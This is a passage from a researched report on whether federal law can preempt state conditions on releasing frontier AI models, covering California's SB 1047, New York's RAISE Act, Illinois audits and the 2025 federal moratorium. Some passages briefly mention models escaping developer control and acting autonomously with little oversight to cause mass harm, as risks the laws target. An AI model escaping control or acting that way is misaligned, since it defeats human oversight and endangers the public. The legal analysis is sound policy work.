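# Federal preemption and state conditions on deploying frontier AI models

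## What a deployment condition is and how federal law can override it

Since 2024 several US states have considered laws that would set conditions on releasing the most powerful AI models, and since May 2025 parts of the federal government have tried to override state AI laws. The laws that states finally adopted omit the strictest kind of rule they had considered, a ban on releasing any model that poses an unreasonable risk of severe harm. Did the threat of a federal override lead state drafters to drop the ban, or do vetoes, lobbying and the wish to match California better explain its removal?

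*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and foreign rules by the Washington research institute CSIS, finds that up to June 2026 the most pro-regulatory state proposals gained little support, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law.

Most of these laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Deploying a model means making it available to third parties. Using it internally or sharing it with outside evaluators does not count as deployment. A deployment condition is any legal requirement a developer must meet before or when deploying a model. Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law.

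### Four kinds of condition

In a hypothetical case, a developer with $2 billion in yearly revenue finishes a frontier model and runs its own bioweapons test, which measures how much the model helps an untrained person make a pathogen. The model fails the test, using a pass mark the developer set in advance.

Under a **deployment prohibition**, the developer may not release the model while the risk remains unreasonable. The version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 imposed such a prohibition. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, developers had to put safeguards in place against an unreasonable risk of critical harm before deploying a model. The developer in the example might train the model to refuse such questions, add a filter that blocks dangerous answers, or restrict access to vetted laboratories,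 and then test again. The prohibition depends on the level of risk, and the failed test is only evidence of that risk. The developer could dispute the evidence, for instance by showing that a textbook helps a novice as much as the model does. The prohibition therefore leaves much to the judgment of the developer and perhaps, later, a court.

The effect of a **required outside audit** depends on when it happens and what the auditor checks. If a law required an independent reviewer to approve every release, the failed test would probably stop the model as effectively as a prohibition. Illinois, the first state to require outside audits, chose a weaker rule. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a large developer there must hire an auditor once a year from 2028 to check its compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks. In these laws, a framework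 is the developer's own published account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that one incident of a specified kind will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The failed model could therefore go on sale months before the auditor reports. The auditor would report a breach if the developer had promised in its framework to hold back any model that failed the bioweapons test, but would have little to object to if the developer had promised only to consider the result.

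A **publication duty** lets the developer release the model once it has published the required document, whatever that document says about the risk. New York's amended law, which closely tracks California's, requires every frontier developer to post a transparency report before deployment. The report must list the model's release date, languages and intended uses, and a way to contact the developer. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also include the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments. The developer in the example would therefore disclose the failed test and could release the model the same day. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois version to securities regulation, where companies disclose and buyers judge for themselves.

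Publication duties can indirectly restrict deployment. New York's amended law bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also penalizes a developer that fails to follow its own framework, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer that has promised in its framework to withhold failing models would therefore break the law by releasing one. But the developer writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

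A **filing requirement** is the mildest of the four. Large developers in New York must give the state's Department of Financial Services their name, contact details and ownership information, and pay a share of the office's costs. Under Illinois law, a covered developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in the state unless it has filed a current statement and paid the fee. Although this is worded as a prohibition, a developer can satisfy it by filing and paying, whatever the bioweapons result.

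Michael Atleson, a lawyer at DLA Piper, told Cybersecurity Law Report that the safeguard duties in New York's signed act are "fundamentally different" from duties to describe risks. The invented case supports his distinction, since only a prohibition, or an audit with a veto over release, would reliably keep the failed model from the public.

### Express, field and conflict preemption

The Supremacy Clause of the Constitution makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". Courts have derived from it several ways a federal statute can displace a state one. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a Congressional Research Service report, describes them.

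Express preemption, the plainest kind, occurs when Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate some matter. Disputes are then about the statute's wording, and often about a savings clause, a provision that lists the state laws Congress means to leave alone. Field preemption occurs without such wording, when federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that courts infer that Congress left no room for the states, as they have for nuclear safety and locomotive equipment. Congress has passed no comprehensive statute on frontier models, so courts do not yet have a comparable body of federal rules from which to infer field preemption.

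Conflict preemption applies when a company cannot obey both federal and state law, or when state law is an obstacle to what Congress set out to achieve. The Supreme Court has found compliance with both laws "impossible" even where a company could have obeyed both by not selling its product at all. That could matter for a state prohibition on deployment. If a future federal statute required developers to offer a model in a form that a state forbade, the state could not safely argue that the developer was free to keep the model off the market.

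An express preemption clause does not rule out implied preemption, so a state law outside the clause's wording may still be preempted if it obstructs the federal statute's purpose. States have some protection because courts presume that Congress does not displace their traditional powers over health and safety unless that was its "clear and manifest purpose". The Supreme Court has applied this presumption inconsistently, and lower courts disagree about whether it still applies when a statute contains an express preemption clause.

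How much state law survives also depends on whether Congress sets a ceiling or a floor. Suppose a federal law required developers only to publish a risk report. As a ceiling, it would bar states from requiring more, so a state prohibition would fall and the developer in the example could release the failed model once it had posted its report. As a floor, it would displace weaker state rules and leave the prohibition standing. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed this kind of "floor preemption" in November 2026, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. Under a floor, someone has to decide which state laws are stronger, which is difficult when each is stricter in some respects. New York requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours and California allows 15 days, but California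 protects whistleblowers and New York's amended act does not.

Congress can also impose a moratorium, which bars states from enforcing their AI laws for a fixed period without replacing those laws with a federal standard.

### What a president can do without Congress

Congress can do all this because the Constitution gives it power over interstate commerce and makes its statutes supreme over state law. A president has no equivalent power. Bullock (2025) explains in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* that an executive order announces policy and directs federal officials. President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws in December 2025, but Bullock notes that the order did not itself preempt any of them.

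Federal agencies can sometimes preempt state law by regulation, but only with authority from Congress. The order told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The commission's governing statute covers telecommunications services, and AI is not one. Lawrence Spiwak, a firm supporter of preemption whom Bullock cites, studied the precedents and still thought the commission "highly unlikely" to succeed. Applying an old statute to AI has also become harder to defend in court, because the Supreme Court has ended judges' deference to agencies' interpretations of statutes. Under the Court's major questions doctrine, an agency also needs clear authorization from Congress before it decides matters of vast economic and political significance.

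The Justice Department can sue a state, but it needs a legal basis for the suit. *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay, argues that authority to litigate is no substitute for authority to make law.

Congress can also influence state law by attaching conditions to the grants it offers, though a state that dislikes a condition can refuse the money and keep its law. *The AI Preemption Executive Order's BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles* (McGrail, 2026) summarizes the limits the Supreme Court set on this practice in *South Dakota v. Dole*. A condition must serve the general welfare, give states clear notice, relate to the purpose of the grant and violate no other part of the Constitution. It also must not be coercive. The Court found coercion in *NFIB v. Sebelius*, where states stood to lose more than 10 percent of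 their budgets.

These limits bind Congress. The executive branch has a further one, because it can impose only conditions that Congress has authorized. The test case is BEAD, a $42.45 billion program that Congress created in 2021 to extend broadband. Executive Order 14365 directed officials to withhold BEAD's "non-deployment" funds, about $21 billion, from states with "onerous" AI laws, as far as federal law allows. (Deployment here means building broadband networks, not releasing AI models.) McGrail, who works for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, argues that the BEAD statute does not permit this. The statute divides the money by a formula based on unserved locations, lists the permitted uses, and never mentions AI. He writes that if officials could withhold funds because AI applications create demand for fast networks, they could do the same to states with restrictive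 cryptocurrency rules.

His argument about the statute seems strong to neutral readers as well as to critics of the order, but he concedes that the coercion argument is weak.

West Virginia, among the most exposed states, would lose the equivalent of 2.8 percent of one year's budget. The BEAD statute also makes any challenge difficult, because it sends disputes to a single federal court in Washington, which must uphold the agency's decision unless it finds corruption, fraud or similar misconduct. States would have to persuade judges that this rule does not cover an agency acting outside its powers.

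The threat to withhold broadband funds can work even if it is unlawful. Bullock points out that a state might wait years for its money while the courts decide, and that small, rural states need the funds more than California or New York do.

### Two arguments that need no federal statute

Opponents of a state AI law can also go to court without any act of Congress behind them, on one of two constitutional grounds.

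Courts have long read the grant of commerce power to Congress as an implied limit on the states, even where Congress has not legislated. This limit is called the dormant Commerce Clause, and the leading recent case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the in-state sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs, wherever they were raised. Because California imports almost all its pork, farmers elsewhere would bear most of the cost. The Court still upheld the dismissal of the producers' suit. The doctrine mainly forbids protectionism, and the ban treated Californian and other farmers alike. The majority also rejected an "almost per se" rule against state laws that in practice control commerce beyond the state's borders.

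That left the balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which even a non-discriminatory law fails if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" in relation to its local benefits. The justices split over this test, which survived with less force than before. Three thought that judges cannot weigh economic costs against moral goods. Four, including two of those three, thought that the producers had not alleged a substantial burden.

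In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) use the clause to argue against New York's RAISE bill. They write for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with investments in AI. They note that a pork farmer could convert the whole business to meet California's rules, run a separate line for California, or stop selling there. But a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download cannot keep copies out of New York, and might face liability when a stranger offers the model there. The Harvard Law Review essay replies that online companies can now locate their users and adapt their products state by state. That reply is convincing for a chatbot that runs on the developer's own servers, but not for a downloadable model. Bullock replies more broadly that the Court in *Pike* distinguished safety laws from the fruit-packing rule it was reviewing, and that whether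 a safety law does enough good is a question for legislators. His view looks stronger under current case law, though downloadable models remain the hard case.

Compelled disclosure raises a different problem. When a state makes a company publish information, it regulates the company's speech, and the outcome often depends on which of three tests a court applies. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe them:

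- Strict scrutiny is the default for laws that dictate what a speaker must say. The state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass.
- The *Central Hudson* test applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- The *Zauderer* test, also for commercial speech, is the most lenient. It allows disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial", reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome.

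Courts used to apply the lenient test to most disclosure laws. That has become less certain since 2018, when the Supreme Court struck down a California notice requirement for crisis pregnancy centers. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has since applied strict scrutiny to a law that made online services report on the risks their products pose to children, reasoning that it required them to "opine on" those risks.

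The first AI test is a challenge by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to post summaries of their training data. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law, but he applied *Central Hudson* and saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. He was not persuaded by the suggestion that no consumer could use the information, which he wrote "strains credulity" in a passage reproduced by the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

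Frontier safety laws may be more vulnerable to legal challenge than AB 2013. The source of a dataset is a fact, but an assessment of catastrophic risk involves considerable judgment about a category the state has defined. In the hypothetical case, the developer would also have to publish something damaging about its own product, and Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges may be warier of such disclosures. The duty to publish a framework looks safer, because the Ninth Circuit has indicated that a state may require companies to disclose their existing policies, and leading developers already publish such frameworks.

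The Commerce Clause argument is stronger against prohibitions, which can keep a product off the market and so burden commerce far more than a duty to write a report. The First Amendment argument applies to publication duties, because they compel the developer to speak, while a prohibition regulates only conduct. There is some overlap. Perault and Ramaswamy also aim the Commerce Clause argument at disclosure rules, and the Illinois audit is open to both arguments because the developer must publish a summary of the auditor's findings. A state that replaced a bare prohibition with a publication duty would therefore weaken the Commerce Clause case against its law but open a First Amendment case. New York's signed act already contained both a prohibition and a duty to publish a safety protocol, so removing the prohibition reduced the act's Commerce Clause exposure and left its First Amendment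 exposure in place.

*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18, 2026, and had not published a decision ten days later. California, New York and Illinois wrote their publication requirements before any appeals court had settled which legal test applies to such requirements.

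## State bills that would have barred unsafe releases, 2024 to June 2025

In August 2024, California's legislature passed a bill to bar unsafe releases of frontier AI models, about nine months before the U.S. House of Representatives voted for a moratorium on state AI laws. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill before the moratorium was proposed. New York's legislature passed a very similar bill in June 2025, while the moratorium was pending in the Senate.

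### California's SB 1047

California state senator Scott Wiener's bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), is usually called SB 1047. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and some expensive modifications of such models. It would have barred developers from putting a covered model to use, or offering it to the public, "if there is an unreasonable risk" that the model would "cause or materially enable a critical harm".

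Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also included casualties or damage on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar severity also counted. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so the developer in the bioweapons example could have relied on its comparison with a textbook.

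The prohibition also applied to the developer's own use of a model, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance. A company that judged a model too dangerous to sell therefore could not have used it in its own business.

Before training a model, the developer would also have had to protect it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down fully, and publish a safety protocol that included a procedure for testing whether the model posed an unreasonable risk. Before using or releasing the finished model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. After release, the developer would have had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours and file a yearly compliance statement signed by a senior officer. From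 2026, an outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year. The attorney general could have sued over violations.

Several of these duties required only reasonable care, and the bill listed four factors for judging it: the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers with similar models, and how rigorously the developer investigated the risk. The prohibition did not mention reasonable care and depended on whether an unreasonable risk existed. A careful developer could therefore in principle have violated it by misjudging a model, although a court would probably have considered the same four factors.

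California's legislators passed the prohibition knowing that federal law might preempt it. One clause made the bill inapplicable wherever federal law preempted it, and another exempted products where the bill's requirements would strictly conflict with a federal contract. The preemption clause changed little, since the Supremacy Clause produces the same result without it.

### The argument that Congress should decide

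Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) lists Google, the open-source organization Mozilla, and eight California Democrats in the House among the bill's opponents. Several opponents argued that states should not regulate frontier models at all.

OpenAI based nearly its whole case on the need for federal regulation. In a letter to Wiener on August 21, 2024, OpenAI (2024) wrote that regulation of frontier models must be "shaped and implemented at the federal level" because of AI's implications for national security and American competitiveness. The company argued that federal agencies have the expertise on biological and nuclear weapons, and that states competing for the same few specialists would spread that expertise too thin. It would have left hiring bias, deepfakes and data center construction to the states.

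Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right. OpenAI mentioned the bill's safety protocols, enforcement by the attorney general and proposed state board for frontier models, but it objected to a state running them and said little about their design. It did not discuss the bill's prohibition on unsafe releases.

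Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, objected to both the bill's content and its origin. In a letter of August 7 (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), she called the science of AI safety too immature to support such rules. She expected developers to stop publishing open-source models if they could be liable for what other people did with them, and thought that some companies might "simply not release models in California". She cited Meta, which had recently withheld an advanced model from Europe because of the rules there. On August 15, she and seven other California Democrats, including Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, asked Newsom to veto the bill, an unusual request because the legislature had not yet passed it.

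Four days later Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to the speaker of the state Assembly. They acknowledged that amendments had improved the bill, and reminded him that they had defended California's privacy and clean-air laws against federal preemption. But they thought that states "should defer to the federal legislative efforts" on the subjects SB 1047 covered. One of their reasons was that if California stopped a developer from publishing a modified model, someone in another state could publish it and Californians could download it. This resembles the later Commerce Clause argument about downloadable models.

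Lofgren and Eshoo were asking California to hold back voluntarily. Their party was in the minority in the House, and Congress had passed no statute on frontier models that the state could defer to. After the veto, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote to the members who had sought it and urged them to lead on national rules, as MacKenzie reports in *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*.

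Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it held large models to strict standards even for basic tasks. He wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading, and pointed to guidance that the federal AI Safety Institute was preparing.

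Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, rejected the view that the state had no role in national security risks from AI, and wrote that "a California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. Lofgren praised the veto the same day in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), but she repeated that the federal government should handle the issue.

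Newsom's veto message did not mention the prohibition. His objection to size thresholds would apply equally to a law that only required large developers to publish reports, so the message is weak evidence that he objected to barring releases in particular. The companies and members of Congress who lobbied him may also have influenced him more than he wrote in a public document. His veto ended California's proposed prohibition about eight months before the House voted for a federal moratorium.

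### New York's RAISE Act, from first print to last

Assemblymember Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, sponsored the next attempt, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. The Assembly version dates from March 5, 2025, according to BillTrack50 (2025), and the Senate version from March 27. Drew writes in *Two State AI Laws to Watch* that the bill resembles SB 1047 and that Encode, a nonprofit advocacy group, backed it as an outside sponsor.

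New York's RAISE Act was narrower than SB 1047 from the start. It had no shutdown requirement, no state board and no rules for companies that rent out computing power. It set the threshold for critical harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, while SB 1047 had used "mass casualties," which it left undefined, or $500 million. The harm also had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from criminal conduct by a model acting largely on its own. An attack on a power grid that human hackers planned with a model's help could have counted under SB 1047 but seems to fall outside New York's definition. Like SB 1047, the RAISE Act covered a developer's own use of a model as well as releases, because its definition of "deploy" exempted only training, development, evaluation and legal compliance.

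The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) went through three prints. The table compares the first print with the third, which the Senate and the Assembly passed.

| Provision | First print, S6953 (March 27) | Passed print, S6953-B (June 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety protocol | Implement and publish one before deployment, specific enough that the developer or a third party can readily check compliance | Implement and publish one before deployment; the requirement about checking compliance is gone |
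| Safeguards | Implement "appropriate safeguards" against unreasonable risk of critical harm before deployment | Identical |
| Deployment prohibition | No deployment that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Identical |
| Outside audit | Every year, with a published report | None |
| Employee protections | No retaliation against employees who disclose a serious risk | None |
| Duties before training | A company about to become a large developer must first publish a protocol | None |
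| Harm inflicted by someone else | Counts if the developer made it "substantially easier or more likely" | Counts only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the other person's conduct was foreseeable as a probable consequence, and reasonable measures could have prevented the harm |
| Federal preemption | The act yields where federal law preempts it | No clause |

The prohibition is worded identically in all three prints, which bar deployment by a large developer "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". A court could have enforced the prohibition by injunction, and the attorney general could also have sought civil penalties.

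Two of the June changes still weakened the prohibition. The narrower rule on harm inflicted by other people limited what counted as critical harm, and therefore what the prohibition covered. In the bioweapons case, the developer could have argued that an attack was a possible but not a probable consequence of the release.

The March version of the bill also required a yearly audit by an outsider, covering compliance with the whole section that contained the prohibition. The auditor would therefore have had to consider whether the developer had released a model it should not have. With the audit removed, only the developer would have judged whether its models could be released, until the attorney general went to court.

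Other amendments strengthened the bill. The final version required developers to test whether a model could escape their control and whether it could become more dangerous when run with more computing power. The March version had required neither test.

Accounts of the bill often mix these versions. Four days after it passed, WRVO's *NY lawmakers want to avoid 'critical harm' by AI* (2025) reported that developers would face a third-party review, but the final version no longer included that requirement.

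*New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025), by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, links the removal of the audit requirement to concerns about its cost and effectiveness. Bores said the employee protections were cut because his office believed that New York labor law already covered "most (if not all)" of the same conduct.

The moratorium seems unlikely to have prompted the cuts, although the timing allows it. The audit and the employee section were both still in the New York State Senate's middle print, S6953-A, and disappeared only in the June 9 print, after the House had passed the moratorium. But a ban on state AI regulation would have blocked the act with or without an audit, so removing the audit offered no protection. Drafters who wanted to reduce federal opposition would more likely have started with the prohibition. They would probably also have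 kept the clause that made the act yield to federal law, which the middle print had already dropped, though that clause had as little legal effect in New York as in California.

### Judging whether a risk is unreasonable

Neither bill defined "unreasonable risk". The RAISE Act would have required a developer to write a testing procedure into its safety protocol, covering misuse, modification and loss of control, then run the tests and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat them. The developer would then have had to add safeguards and decide whether the remaining risk was unreasonable.

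A court reviewing that decision would probably have borrowed from negligence law, which weighs the likelihood and severity of a harm against the burden of avoiding it. Suppose the developer estimates a 1 in 100 chance that its model will enable an attack causing $1 billion in damage, and a filter would cut the chance to 1 in 1,000. The filter lowers the expected loss from $10 million to $1 million, so if it costs $5 million, releasing the model without it looks unreasonable. The remaining 1 in 1,000 chance is harder to judge. The only further precaution may be to withhold the model, and the developer would then have to weigh the danger against the model's benefits.

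The probabilities in this calculation are invented, and real ones would be hard to estimate. Lofgren had raised this difficulty against SB 1047, writing that no standardized evaluations existed that would let a developer confirm "with confidence" that a system could cause critical harm. The AI Alliance, a group that defends open-source AI, made a broader complaint about New York's bill in a letter of June 10, 2025, arguing that it required protocols "without clear standards for satisfactory procedures and mitigations" and would therefore expose businesses to uncertainty and inconsistent enforcement.

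When it announced the letter, the AI Alliance warned that the bill would effectively block the release of open-source frontier models in New York. Vagueness is a bigger problem for those models than for a chatbot on a company's own servers. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot add a filter or withdraw it, and users can remove its safeguards. The bill required developers to test for such modifications, and a cautious lawyer might well have advised them not to release the model.

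Supporters of the bill defended the flexible standard. Encode argued that detailed technical rules would soon be out of date, that industry would have opposed them too, and that "unreasonable risk" already has a well-understood meaning in other areas of law. The Institute for Law & AI wrote that neither SB 1047 nor the RAISE Act imposed any particular safety measure, and that companies only had to publish a plan and act reasonably. That description is more accurate for New York's RAISE Act than for California's SB 1047, which required a shutdown capability.

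The familiar legal meaning of "unreasonable risk" helps less than Encode suggests. Courts have worked out what the phrase means in fields such as product safety by deciding many cases about injuries that had already happened. Under the RAISE Act, developers would have had to apply it in advance to disasters with no precedent.

Bores's description makes the prohibition sound much easier to apply. "If their testing shows an unreasonable risk, they can't release that model," he said in TechSpective's *Prudent Guardrails for the AI Race* (2025). He also wrote in Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom* that companies must not release models that "their own tests find" too risky. On this reading, a developer designs the tests and acts on the results, without having to guess what a court will think. MultiState similarly read the bill as a ban on releasing a model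 that "the developer determines" would create the risk.

The printed text is stricter, because under it test results are only evidence of the risk. A company that ran weak tests and got reassuring results could still have broken the law. Bores's reading would give developers more certainty, but it would also favor those that don't look hard for danger, since a company that never finds an unreasonable risk could always release its model. The printed text removes that incentive and leaves more for the courts to decide.

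His account does answer the vagueness objection in the case that probably worried legislators most, where a developer releases a model even though its own sound test revealed a grave danger. Few people would call the rule unclear in that case. The objection still holds when the tests are ambiguous or experts disagree about what they measure.

Some legislators also thought the damage threshold was arbitrary. In the Assembly debate, Jacob Blumencranz pointed out that a plane crash with 87 deaths would not count as critical harm, while one with 110 would. Bores answered that the bill needed a cutoff and that existing liability law already dealt with harm after it occurred. He wanted developers to plan for the most extreme cases.

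### The vote in New York

Both houses passed the bill on June 12, 2025. The vote counts in *RTFB The RAISE Act* add up to 119 to 22 in the Assembly, where Republicans split almost evenly, and 58 to 1 in the Senate. Bloomberg Law's *New York Legislature Approves Sweeping AI Safety Measure* (2025) noted that the technology industry had opposed the bill and that other states were backing away from regulating AI. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, raised objections similar to Newsom's. It told WRVO that it would accept state rules for specific uses of AI, such as health care decisions, but not a blanket law on models, and that it preferred a national standard.

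Legislators in Michigan (HB 4668), Illinois and Massachusetts also proposed frontier-model laws in 2025. None had advanced as far as New York's bill. MultiState names SB 1047 as the last major AI safety bill to have reached a governor.

The RAISE Act's sponsors knew that Congress might block it. They opposed the ten-year moratorium in a statement on the New York State Senate website, writing that "no industry should be shielded from oversight for ten years". Bores partly agreed with those who had told California to wait. He told WRVO that AI policy should "in many ways" be federal, but that "the feds are taking their time" and states should experiment in the meantime.

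New York's legislators thus passed a deployment prohibition, as worded in March, after one chamber of Congress had voted for a moratorium that would override it. This is evidence, though not decisive, against the idea that the threat of preemption alone made state drafters give up on prohibitions. The legislators may have expected the moratorium to fail. They may also have felt free to pass a strong bill because they expected Governor Hochul to soften it. New York governors can negotiate changes in return for a signature, and MultiState reported that Hochul had done so with about one bill in seven. The Senate did not deliver the RAISE Act to her until December 9, 2025, according to Plural Policy's *S 6953* (2025), so opponents had almost six months to press for changes.

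## The ten-year federal moratorium and its 99–1 defeat, May to July 2025

On May 22, 2025, three weeks before New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The moratorium was one section of H.R. 1, a tax and spending package called the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The moratorium contained no federal rules for AI developers to replace the state laws. Senate Republicans drafted four versions of their own in June, and on July 1 the Senate removed the whole section.

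### What the House barred

The bill would have barred states from enforcing, until 2035, any state or local law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems that had entered interstate commerce. Legislatures could still have passed such laws. The definitions went far beyond frontier models. An automated decision system was any computation based on machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI whose score or recommendation materially influenced a human decision, so a formula that landlords use to screen tenants would probably have counted.

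There were two exceptions. The first had three conditions, and a law had to meet all of them:

- Its primary purpose and effect had to be to remove legal obstacles to AI, to help people deploy or operate it, or to streamline procedures such as licensing, zoning and reporting so that adoption became easier.
- It could not impose any substantive requirement on AI, such as one concerning design, performance, data handling, documentation, civil liability or taxes. This condition did not apply to requirements under federal law, or under a generally applicable law that treated comparable non-AI systems in the same way.
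- Any fee or bond had to be reasonable, based on cost, and the same for comparable non-AI systems.

Because a law had to meet all the conditions, the allowance for generally applicable laws was narrower than it looks. A consumer-protection statute that treats all software alike would meet the second condition but fail the first, because its purpose is not to promote AI. To keep enforcing it against an AI company, a state would have had to argue that the statute did not regulate AI.

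The second exception was simpler. It saved any provision "to the extent that" violating it carried a criminal penalty.

The House Energy and Commerce Committee had rejected a Democratic amendment to delete the moratorium by 29 votes to 24, during a session of more than 26 hours. Center for American Progress Action's *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments' Ability* reports that 215 Republicans voted for the package on the floor. The account is hostile and was written in 2026, when some of those members were campaigning for local control over data centers.

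### Why the Senate brought in broadband money

Republicans planned to pass H.R. 1 through budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve a bill by simple majority, whereas most bills need 60 votes to end debate. A reconciliation bill must satisfy the Byrd rule, which excludes provisions that do not affect the federal budget or affect it only incidentally to some other aim. A ban on enforcing state laws has no obvious effect on the budget by itself. The House had placed the ban beside $500 million for the Commerce Department to modernize its own computer systems, but that funding did not depend on what states did. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican who wanted national rules, was already unsure in May that the ban could get through Senate procedure, according to Fortune (2025).

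Making the ban a condition of a federal grant was a way around the Byrd Rule. Arnold and Bullock (2025) explain in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* that the ban had to be a "necessary term or condition" of federal spending. A state that took the grant would promise not to enforce its AI laws.

Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, tied the moratorium to BEAD, the $42.45 billion broadband program. His June 5 text, reprinted in the advocacy group TCAI's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025), added $500 million to BEAD and let states spend grants on AI infrastructure as well as broadband. It required states to certify that they were observing the moratorium. If a state broke the moratorium, the Commerce Department could commit no more BEAD money to it and could take back money already awarded. The exceptions largely followed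 the House text, but Cruz left out the one for criminal penalties.

Cruz's committee presented this as a condition on grants. Nicole Alvarez, an analyst at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, disagreed in *The Senate's AI Ban Applies to Every State, Not Just BEAD Recipients*. She argued that the sentence imposing the ban applied to every "eligible entity", which in practice means every state, and did not mention money. The funding clauses only penalized states that violated the ban. Her reading fits the text closely. On her reading, the rewrite failed to make the ban a condition of a grant, because the ban bound every state regardless of funding.

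On June 25 the committee published another text, renaming the moratorium a "temporary pause" and applying it only to states that received BEAD money after the bill became law.

### How much money a state would have risked

Cruz said that only the new $500 million was at stake and that states could decline it. In *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025), Alvarez and her colleague Adam Conner replied that the June 25 text imposed the pause on anyone receiving money under "this section", meaning the statute behind all $42.45 billion. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the Byrd rule, had approved the text, but Bloomberg reported on June 26 that she had told Cruz it might break the rules and advised a rewrite. A June 27 version tied most of the conditions to the new money. On June 30, Cruz and Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior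 Democrat, were still disputing how much money was at stake, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025).

Each of them was partly right about the final Senate draft, which Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, posted on her website. Only a state that accepted some of the new $500 million had to observe the pause. But if such a state broke its promise, the Commerce Department could withdraw "grant funds awarded" to it, a phrase the draft did not limit to the new money. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, had found the same problem in an earlier version and noted that a state could lose its whole BEAD grant for an unintentional violation.

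The bargain was therefore a poor one for any state that valued its AI laws. The draft reserved $25 million of the new fund for negotiating bulk-purchase agreements, which left $475 million, or $9.5 million per state if split equally among the fifty. Utah's existing BEAD grant was $317 million, according to a memo on the Senate Commerce Committee website. Utah would have put a grant more than thirty times as large at risk by taking the new money, and it could have kept both the grant and its AI laws by declining.

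Critics doubted that states would have a free choice. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department runs BEAD, had already revoked three states' approved plans for spending their grants. On the day Cruz called the pause optional, Lutnick wrote that the bill "ends the chaos of 50 different state laws". An optional pause could have done that only if every state accepted the modest grant offered in return.

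Bullock and Arnold thought that AI companies could probably also have sued to enforce the pause themselves, without relying on Lutnick. The Supreme Court had allowed airlines to block state rules under a similarly worded ban in the Airline Deregulation Act. A developer could have raised the pause as a defense to a state lawsuit, or asked a federal court for a ruling before the state acted.

### The arguments for and against

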